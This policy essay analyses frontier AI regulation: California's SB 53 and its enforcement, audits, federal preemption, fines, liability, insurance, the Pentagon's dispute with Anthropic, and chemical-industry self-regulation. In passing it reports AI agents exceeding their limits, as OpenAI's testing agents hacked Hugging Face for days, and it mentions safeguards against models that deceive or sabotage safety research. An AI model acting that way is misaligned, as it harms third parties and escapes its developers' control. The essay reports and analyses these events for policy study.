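An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030. The delay was meant to give the AI auditing industry, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called nascent, time to grow. Legislators dropped the requirement, and Illinois then became the first state to require audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The developer hires the auditor, who must be independent and experienced and must get access to all the necessary material, according to DLA Piper (2026).

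Two California bills from 2025 addressed who is fit to do this work. SB 813 would have had the state designate private organisations to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, and the original version of the bill gave certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. Under the more modest AB 1405, auditors who carry out audits required by state law would have to enrol with a state agency, avoid conflicts of interest, and accept a public channel for complaints about their conduct. Neither bill would have made a frontier developer undergo an audit. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would make large developers hire auditors whom the federal government licenses and oversees.

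Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who is drafting a similar law, worries about companies choosing and paying their own auditors. Accountants who audit a company's books have the same conflict of interest, but they at least apply rules that the company did not write. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, said at the same event that legislators first have to define what an AI audit measures. Much of the Illinois audit will check whether a developer follows its own framework, so the company sets the standard, which is also a weakness of the audit in the White House Accord.

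### The first year of SB 53

California has made it hard for anyone outside the government and the companies to see how well its law is working, because they cannot count the incidents that developers have reported. Incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which will not publish even anonymized summaries until 2027, according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* noted that when the law took effect, the office had no official reporting system ready, only contact details on its website.

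The first public accusation of a breach came within six weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it classed as high risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI's safety framework calls for safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. Fortune (2026) reported a complaint by the Midas Project that the model had reached the risk level that triggers those safeguards but that OpenAI had apparently released it without them.

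OpenAI answered that the watchdog had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue long tasks without human help. But OpenAI published this clarification in the safety report it released with the model, so it chose the lenient reading of its rule just when the strict one might have delayed a product. The California Attorney General's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing state law.

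A more serious test of SB 53 came in July, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. It is unclear whether the law required OpenAI to report the attack. According to the National Law Review's summary, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury, and neither has been reported. The attack would count as a catastrophe only if the damage were enormous. OpenAI might still have had to report it if a model deceived the company to subvert safety controls, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes as deliberately evading safeguards. But OpenAI could argue that its agents had only exploited a badly built testing environment.

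California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 1 October, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November. According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), he alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages, and withheld "the full universe of incidents known to the company". Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

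If these allegations are true, SB 53 has not yet fully informed the state about what happens inside the companies. Most of the 80 incidents may have been too minor to count as critical, or OpenAI may not have reported some that it should have. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later policy, but concludes that California still needs to make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents and to strengthen its ability to evaluate models.

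California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the older and broader statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance on its title page, not SB 53. The choice makes sense even if he thinks OpenAI also violated the newer law. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up profits from risky practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). SB 53 mainly provides for fines. A nuisance claim also lets him argue that the testing was dangerous whether or not it followed OpenAI's framework.

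OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company has found. The objection is partly fair, since Anthropic, Google and Meta had similar accidents in 2026. But the attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days, and, according to the complaint, OpenAI learned of it from the victim.

### Anthropic's two documents

thezvi's remark that Anthropic wrote one document for California and kept another alongside it is accurate, and Anthropic never hid the arrangement. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53. It said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary policy, and that this could go beyond the law or differ from it.

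The compliance document covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. It sorts models into tiers by capability and explains how the company protects model weights and responds to incidents. The voluntary policy covers much the same dangers, but it also contains the roadmap of safety goals, the recommendations for the whole industry and the promise to delay if Anthropic is well ahead of its rivals. The promises most directly related to racing are therefore in the voluntary policy.

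Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer that "fails to comply with its own AI framework", according to an analysis by the state legislature. This is the framework the company publishes to satisfy the law. Anthropic's promise to delay is not in its framework, so California would have trouble fining the company for breaking the promise. The state could still act if Anthropic lied, because SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risks and how a developer manages them.

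Lawyers have good reason to want a precise and stable document for the regulator, and Anthropic might write fewer ambitious statements if each one could lead to a fine. Keeping two documents therefore does not show that the company takes only the voluntary policy seriously. The separation also protects Anthropic less than it seems to, because a developer can change its legal framework too, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic could have withdrawn its promise to pause in February 2026 even if the promise had been in the compliance framework.

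The arrangement makes it harder for the public to know what Anthropic has promised. Customers and recruits who admire the Responsible Scaling Policy may assume that California enforces it. OpenAI ran the opposite risk, that its main public policy could be used against it. The Midas Project based its complaint on that policy, OpenAI's safety framework.

### How the law changes a promise

After the Seoul summit, a company could decline to sign, sign and publish nothing, or publish a framework and ignore it. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, and they can be fined for ignoring it. Unlike developers in Han and colleagues' models of sanctioned pledges, they cannot refuse to take part, but they still decide most of what they promise.

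AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thinks this approach demands little of a company, which only has to adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it and change it openly when necessary. He found OpenAI's alleged breach so embarrassing for that reason.

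The $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of even the smallest developer required to publish a framework. In the two-firm example, where the payoffs are in billions, the fine reduces the payoff for rushing by 0.001, but deterring the firm takes a reduction of more than 3. Detection is also uncertain. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Companies may still fear a violation because it could damage their reputation or help a plaintiff in another lawsuit.

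A fine can also lead companies to promise less. Suppose a promise is worth $400,000 to a company in goodwill from customers, staff and officials. The company sees a 40 percent chance that it will later want to break the promise, and expects the state to catch it half the time if it does. With a fine of $1 million, the promise has an expected cost of 0.4 × 0.5 × $1 million, or $200,000, so it is worth making. With a fine of $3 million, the expected cost is $600,000, and the company is better off leaving the promise out or replacing "will" with "may".

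The company is most likely to drop the promises it expects to want to break. These include the ones that matter most, because a promise to pause restrains a company only when it would rather continue. A bigger fine makes the remaining promises more reliable but can also lead the company to make fewer of them.

Legislators can limit this effect by prescribing part of the content. SB 53 requires a framework to cover certain topics, including risk thresholds and safeguards. There is no good evidence yet that SB 53 has made frameworks vaguer. xAI weakened the wording of its framework in August 2025, a month before Newsom signed the law, though it may have expected the law to pass.

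### Attempts to override the states

State laws apply only as long as Congress and the courts let them stand. A federal law can preempt, or override, state laws. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to block most state regulation of AI for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision from a budget bill.

President Trump then tried to block state AI laws without Congress. His order of 11 December 2025 directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge these laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some of the money in BEAD, a $42 billion programme to extend broadband internet, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). This restriction applies only to "non-deployment" funds, which states can spend on purposes other than building networks.

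This financial incentive aimed at governments has not worked on the three states with frontier laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act the week after the order, and Illinois passed its law seven months later. Part of the reason may be that the amount at stake is small relative to state budgets. California's whole allocation under the programme was about $1.9 billion, spread over several years, while the state spends more than $300 billion a year. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argues that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. States that expect a court to agree with him have little reason to give in.

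Colorado did retreat from its 2024 AI Act, which dealt mainly with discrimination in decisions such as hiring. xAI and the Justice Department challenged the act in court, and the state replaced it in May 2026, before any court had ruled, with a law that relies mostly on notices to consumers. The Federal Trade Commission has since sought comment on a proposed policy that would treat laws like Colorado's original one as preempted where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC says the agency lacks the power to do this.

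Congress clearly has the power to preempt state laws. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that a House draft in June 2026 would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. OpenAI's blueprint from the same month proposed that Congress write the duties from the California, New York and Illinois measures into federal law and then preempt the states, an approach the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls "reverse federalism." The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would bar states from placing new duties on developers in transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting, which cover most of what the three state laws do.

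On 19 November Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, instead proposed a federal floor, a national minimum that states may exceed. Her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to this version, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). She may still be able to advance it without him in the new Democratic House elected in November.

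Schruers argues for one national standard because different state rules raise costs, especially for small businesses, some of which might withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult. His association, CCIA, estimates that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that depends on CCIA's assumptions about faster AI adoption.

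The argument that complying with different state laws costs too much is weak for frontier laws. Small businesses do not train models with 10^26 operations, and the three states use the same thresholds. A large developer could handle most of the remaining differences by following the strictest rule, reporting every incident within 72 hours (or 24 in an emergency) and hiring one auditor. The argument will become stronger if other states pass laws that differ from these three. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

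A better reason for a national law is that catastrophic risks cross state borders. A federal agency could also use classified information that a state emergency office may never see. Even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, thinks the federal government should handle these risks. But he says "three years is a lifetime in AI" and objects that a fixed ban could leave states unable to respond to new dangers.

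A federal floor would let states keep experimenting while giving the whole country some protection, but someone would have to decide which state laws are more protective than the federal one. If federal law required a full report within 15 days and a state required a brief one within 72 hours, each would be stricter in one respect. Companies would still have to follow several sets of rules, which is the problem they want preemption to solve.

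Full preemption could leave no rule at all. The July text of the FRONTIER Act does not tie its preemption clause to the federal duties that would replace the state ones. A technology company could challenge the duty to publish safety information as a violation of free speech. If it won, the duty would disappear, but the ban on state laws could remain.

Fiefia, Schruers and Butler debated these questions in Washington on 1 December. Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within a year, and Butler did not expect a president to sign one in that time. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

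## Liability, insurance, subsidies and government purchasing

State fines are tiny compared with a frontier developer's revenue, but its conduct can also affect larger sums. Courts can make it pay for damage, insurers can charge it more, governments can subsidize its safety work, and large customers can buy from competitors.

Reuters (2026) reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. That is about $124,000 a minute. The figure is only a rough estimate, because it comes from one unnamed source and projects recent revenue over a full year.

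| Sum | Amount | Time to earn it at $65 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| California's largest fine for one violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| Largest fine for a later violation in New York or Illinois | $3 million | 24 minutes |
| Anthropic's 2025 Pentagon contract, at most | $200 million | 27 hours |
| Anthropic's 2025 settlement with authors over pirated books | $1.5 billion | 8 days |
| The EU's largest fine, 3 percent of turnover | $1.95 billion | 11 days |
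| Six weeks of revenue | $7.5 billion | 6 weeks |

The European fine is based on the previous financial year's turnover, so it takes a smaller share of current revenue from a company that is growing quickly. If revenue has grown fivefold since then, a fine of 3 percent of that year's turnover equals about two days of current revenue.

### The cost of a six-week delay

A company that delays a model by six weeks keeps selling its existing models, so it loses the extra profit the new model would have earned in that time, plus whatever it loses to rivals afterwards.

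Suppose the new model would raise revenue by a fifth, and the company keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar after paying for computing power. A six-week delay would then cost it about $0.6 billion. If rivals also took customers worth 5 percent of its revenue for a year, it would lose another $1.3 billion, for a total of $1.9 billion. These percentages are invented, but they show why a lasting loss of customers can matter more than postponed sales.

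A full account would include other costs and some benefits. The company does its own research without the new model's help, and investors may pay less for its shares. Chips reserved for training may stand idle unless the company can use them to serve customers. But the company may also avoid an accident or a theft, and its caution may attract recruits. The public's benefit from a safer model does not appear in the company's accounts.

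If every developer delayed together, none would lose customers to the others, and each would lose only the $0.6 billion. But a company that didn't delay would avoid that loss and could also win its rivals' customers. If it won as many as it would lose by delaying alone, it would gain $1.9 billion. The largest European fine would deter it only if punishment were almost certain. With an even chance of punishment, the fine would have to exceed $3.8 billion.

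### When a reward is cheaper than a penalty

Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2017), in *Carrots vs. Sticks*, start from a case in which rewards and penalties work equally well. If a precaution costs $99, a company will take it to earn a reward of $100 or to avoid a penalty of $100. Uncertain inspection and mistaken inspectors weaken both by the same amount. The reward or penalty has to be at least

*e* / [*p*(1 − *ε*₁ − *ε*₂)],

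where *e* is the cost of the precaution and *p* is the chance of inspection. The two error terms are the chance that inspectors judge a careful company careless, and the chance that they judge a careless one careful.

Suppose the precaution is the $1.9 billion delay and inspectors check half the time. If they wrongly condemn 10 percent of careful companies and wrongly clear 30 percent of careless ones, the penalty has to be $6.3 billion, compared with $3.8 billion if they made no errors. Errors on this scale are plausible in AI safety, where experts often disagree about what a test result means.

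If each reward and each penalty costs the same to apply, penalizing companies that do not comply is cheaper than rewarding those that do when more than half comply. Inspectors' mistakes reduce this advantage because they lead to penalties for careful companies.

Rewards are more useful than punishments when the authority does not know what it can reasonably demand. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest give the example of a rule to compose good music, which most people could not obey with reasonable effort. In AI, a law can sensibly punish a company for skipping a known test. A prize or grant is a better way to encourage researchers to invent a reliable way to control systems more capable than people, because it would not make sense to punish them for failing.

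A government can also use one penalty to threaten many companies, but it has to pay each reward separately. In the paper's example, a dictator with a single bullet threatens people one after another, and because each obeys, the bullet is still there for the next. A regulator with enough lawyers for one large case could do something similar if it announced which company it would pursue first. The threat weakens if companies can act together, which is a real concern because there are few frontier developers. If five of them all broke the rule, they would know that only one faced punishment.

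Companies and taxpayers have opposite interests in the choice between penalties and rewards. Under a penalty, even a company that complies pays for the precaution, while a reward covers that cost and often more. Rewards therefore also attract new entrants, so a government that paid every frontier developer to be careful might end up with more of them. In Han and colleagues' model, more competitors make the race harder to restrain.

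### Liability and the limits of what a company can pay

Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens, so nobody else has to decide in advance which precautions it should take. Suppose an accident would do $20 billion of damage, and a precaution that costs $100 million would lower the probability of the accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. The precaution cuts expected damage from $400 million to $200 million. A company that would have to pay for all the damage saves an expected $200 million by spending $100 million, so it takes the precaution.

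If the company can pay only $5 billion before going bankrupt, its expected payment falls from $100 million to $50 million, and the precaution is no longer worth the money. The economist Steven Shavell described this weakness in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). The incentive to take precautions weakens for any company, however rich, if the potential damage exceeds what it can pay.

If a catastrophe closed Anthropic, the company could pay victims far less than its valuation suggests. Its reported valuation had passed $900 billion by September 2026, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, but that figure reflects the profits investors expect, most of which would disappear if the company closed. Shareholders would not have to contribute more than they had already invested.

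Liability also fails when victims cannot show who harmed them. If they could prove their case only one time in four, the rich company in the example would save $50 million by taking the precaution, the same as the poor one. A criminal may use several models to plan an attack, or run a downloaded copy that leaves no record with its developer. Any evidence may be in the developer's own logs. The developer can also argue that the criminal caused the harm.

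In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle with authors, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The authors had two advantages that most victims of an unsafe model would lack. The files were identifiable, and US copyright law sets a range of damages for each work, so the authors did not have to prove what each copy had cost them.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will make some claims easier. It treats software as a product and applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Only individuals can claim, for injury or for damage to their property or data, so a company such as Hugging Face could not use the directive after an attack. In 2025 the European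 Commission dropped a separate proposal on liability for AI.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that courts should award punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals that an AI developer risked a disaster too large for it to pay for. If an accident did $10 million of damage but had a one in a thousand chance of doing $1 trillion, the developer would owe an extra $1 billion, while it still existed and could pay.

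To do this calculation, a court would have to settle on the one-in-a-thousand figure, and experts' estimates of AI risk differ by much more than a factor of ten. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual harm. That would limit punitive damages in this example to less than $100 million, so Weil's proposal would probably need new legislation.

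### Insurers exclude AI and sell new policies

Insurance can turn the risk of a large, unlikely loss into a yearly cost. If a policy pays up to $1 billion and the insurer puts the yearly chance of a full claim at 2 percent, it must charge at least $20 million a year. If an audit shows that better controls halve that chance, the premium can fall by $10 million a year, which gives the insured company a reason to spend up to that much each year on the controls.

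But under this policy, the insurer loses $1 billion whether the accident does $1 billion or $100 billion of damage. It therefore has no financial reason to charge more for a model whose accidents are no more frequent but could be a hundred times worse.

Several insurers have tried to avoid AI risks. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, made optional exclusions for generative AI available from January 2026. Insurers especially fear that one faulty model could harm thousands of customers at once. They usually rely on accidents being independent, so that premiums from all their customers can cover the losses of the few who have accidents.

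When an insurer excludes a risk from a policy, the policyholder still has a reason to be careful, because it must pay for any damage itself, up to the value of its assets. But the insurer no longer inspects the policyholder for that risk or compensates victims.

Frontier developers have little insurance for a very large accident. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged coverage of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of its sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million would pay for only 1.5 percent of a $20 billion accident. OpenAI and Anthropic had both considered setting aside investors' money to settle claims.

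Other insurers have begun to cover AI risks. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, combines a safety standard for AI agents, audits against that standard, and insurance. In February 2026 the voice-AI company ElevenLabs announced that it had insured its agents this way. Armilla, another start-up, works with underwriters at Lloyd's of London on policies that pay when an AI product performs worse than it did in an initial assessment.

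These policies mostly protect businesses against ordinary failures, such as a chatbot that promises the wrong refund, but they could influence frontier developers indirectly. If agents built on a safer model cost less to insure, businesses would pay more for that model. A government could also require developers to carry insurance, as many governments do for nuclear operators. A developer that nobody would insure could not operate under such a rule, although on present evidence insurers might refuse to cover any of them.

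### Small grants for safety research

Governments, charities and companies have paid for AI safety work, but the sums are small.

| Programme | Amount | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| US National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy, safe learning systems, 2023 | $20 million | Mostly universities |
| Frontier Model Forum, AI Safety Fund, 2023 | Over $10 million | Independent researchers |
| OpenAI, Superalignment Fast Grants, 2023 | $10 million | Outside researchers and students |
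| UK government, systemic safety grants, 2024 | £8.5 million | Outside researchers |
| UK-led Alignment Project, as of February 2026 | About £27 million, with donated computing power available as well | Outside researchers |

The five programmes together are worth less than $90 million, or about twelve hours of Anthropic's revenue at the July rate. Most of the money pays for knowledge, in line with the argument that rewards should do so. None of it pays a frontier developer to delay a model. In the two-firm example, that would cost more than $3 billion per firm, over thirty times the programmes' combined value.

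One advantage of published research over a payment to a particular company is that developers in every country can use it. A cheaper test for deception makes safety work less expensive in Beijing as much as in San Francisco, and no company has to relocate or sign an agreement to benefit. But published research does not remove the temptation to rush, and a company can use the time it saves to build a stronger model.

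Tax relief is much larger but does not favour safety research. Since 2025, US law has again allowed companies to deduct the cost of domestic research immediately, whether it makes a model safer or more capable.

The US government briefly tried to attach safety conditions to federal land that developers wanted for AI data centres. In January 2025 President Biden ordered agencies to lease the land on terms that included security measures and an evaluation of the national-security implications of the models developed there. President Trump revoked the order that July, so it is unknown whether developers would have accepted the conditions in exchange for land and faster permits.

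### Safeguards as a condition of sale

A government can also make safeguards a condition of its purchases, as the Pentagon did for security. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) states that Anthropic received a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and that officials and cloud providers test each new version of Claude before the military uses it.

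In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. One set of contract terms could have applied to all four rivals at once. But a company that declined the terms would have given up only about a day's revenue at Anthropic's 2026 rate. The contract was worth more relative to Anthropic's revenue in 2025, when the company was much smaller, and a government customer also brings prestige and other business.

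White House instructions from April 2025 require federal agencies to test high-impact uses of AI before they begin. These rules cover whether a system works properly for the agency, but not how quickly the developer trains its next model or how it uses that model internally.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon used its buying power against a developer's restrictions. Judge Rita Lin's order for the California court sets out the undisputed facts. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how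 the military used Claude, or change or shut down a deployed model.

In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every Pentagon contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and said that otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

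The threat of losing other customers put much more pressure on Anthropic than the loss of the contract. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the maximum value of the contract. Judge Lin noted that the government had not rebutted this estimate. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns before she suspended the measures on 26 March.

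Hegseth had issued formal designations under two procurement laws. Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts, which reached opposite results. Lawfare found only one earlier publicly reported use of these powers.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk under the law | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
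| Did Anthropic meet the definition? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion from Pentagon work upheld |

The judges drew different conclusions from much the same evidence. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the appeals court relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and on Anthropic's alleged objection to a possible military operation. Judge Lin had found that the agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, was using the ordinary commercial Claude and that Anthropic promptly helped fix the problem. She also found that, before the ban, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the operation. She gave weight to an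 email that a senior Pentagon official sent Anthropic one day after the formal designation, saying they were "very close" to a deal.

The most important part of the appeals ruling for AI safety concerns training. According to National Law Review, the majority held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks, whatever the company's reasons. On this reading, an agency could exclude a developer because of a safeguard that the agency considers a threat to its mission. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers only hostile or deceptive manipulation. She warned that the government could now designate any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions the government dislikes.

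The ruling covers Pentagon work and does not bar Anthropic from working with the rest of the government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The California injunction against the wider measures remained in force (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse argued that the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

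The Pentagon could reasonably want to decide how to use a product it had bought, and Judge Lin agreed that it was free to choose another supplier. But its purchasing policy rewarded developers for setting fewer restrictions than their rivals. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in that deal were "safety theater". If all the suppliers had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had less leverage, but an agreement among them to refuse the sale could have been an illegal boycott.

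The dispute was about how a customer may use a model, so it does not show that a government would punish a developer for slowing down. It does illustrate Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest's warning that whoever controls a penalty may falsely claim a violation. Judge Lin found something close to this when she called the official reasons a pretext, but the appeals court saw a genuine concern about a supplier. Anthropic's valuation rose despite the ban, but the injunction blocked most of the ban's effects, so the rise does not show that a company can easily withstand such a penalty.

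### When a fine becomes a price

A penalty can also fail because it changes how people think about an obligation. *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, reports an experiment at ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes collected their children late. After four weeks of observation, six centres began fining parents 10 shekels, then less than $3, for each child collected more than ten minutes late, while the other four changed nothing.

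Late pickups at the six centres rose over the following weeks to about twice their previous level, and they stayed there after the centres abolished the fine twelve weeks after introducing it. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents may have felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting until the fine turned her extra time into a service they could buy. Alternatively, they suggest, parents may have feared some unknown consequence, such as the centre refusing their child, and learned from the fine that nothing worse would happen.

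The second explanation applies more easily to companies because it does not depend on guilt. A developer that fears an unpredictable government reaction may relax if a law limits the penalty to $1 million. But authorities can do more than impose fines. California's Attorney General is already asking a court to change how OpenAI works, and the European Commission can restrict a model's sale. A company cannot treat a fine as simply the price of breaking a rule if it may also be forced to stop.

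The first explanation applies less directly to AI developers. A late parent sees the teacher who has to wait, while most of the people an unsafe model might hurt are strangers to the company. Companies also routinely weigh costs and benefits, so there may be less guilt for a fine to displace. But employees make the decisions, and a fine could still weaken the goodwill of those who joined a developer because they care about safety.

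The experiment tested one very small fine on parents in one city, and Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would reduce lateness. The $1.95 billion in the table is large, so the experiment is more relevant to the eight-minute fines. Lateness did not fall again when the centres abolished their fine, so if Congress overrides the state laws without replacing their penalties, any goodwill those penalties displaced may not return.

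## Self-regulation in the chemical and nuclear industries

Long before AI developers wrote their own safety frameworks, two industries responded to disasters by regulating themselves. US nuclear operators did so after the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, and US chemical manufacturers did so after the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India. Researchers have since had decades to study the results.

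### Responsible Care

The leak from Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful company could do little alone to restore its reputation.

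In 1989 the chemical industry's main US trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care, a programme that Canadian producers had started. Every member had to take part. According to Lenox (2004, *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*), companies hoped to avoid costly government intervention.

The programme consisted of ten principles and six codes, with over 100 management practices. These specified what procedures companies should have but not what results they should achieve. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association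 could expel members but had never done so for poor performance.

Such a programme might still work if the worst companies felt embarrassed at meetings and learned better methods there. But a dirty company could join to look like the clean ones and then do little. Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already identified this kind of collective-action problem in Responsible Care.

King and Lenox could test which happened because US law makes factories report their releases of toxic chemicals. They studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect for its size and branch of the industry. Members tended to be large and well known, but they had higher emissions than similar companies when the programme began.

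Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The yearly difference was about 6 percent of the standard deviation, a measure of how much firms differed. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, though this check relied on the few firms that joined or left during the period.

The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half in those years, which the association could have credited to the programme. But after 1990 the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by less than 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn public attention to companies outside it.

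Companies that expect trouble cutting pollution may be the most eager to join, which would make the programme look worse than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this bias with data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They used factors that influence a company's decision to join but should not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. Their earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Political pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey may lead the whole company to join, which makes its Louisiana plant a member even without pressure in Louisiana.

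By this method, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so membership set the average plant back more than three years. The estimate assumes that Dow does not take cleaner equipment developed for New Jersey and install it in Louisiana.

The same two economists found a much better result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimate that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69 percent. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital, according to their presentation *Does industry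 self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*

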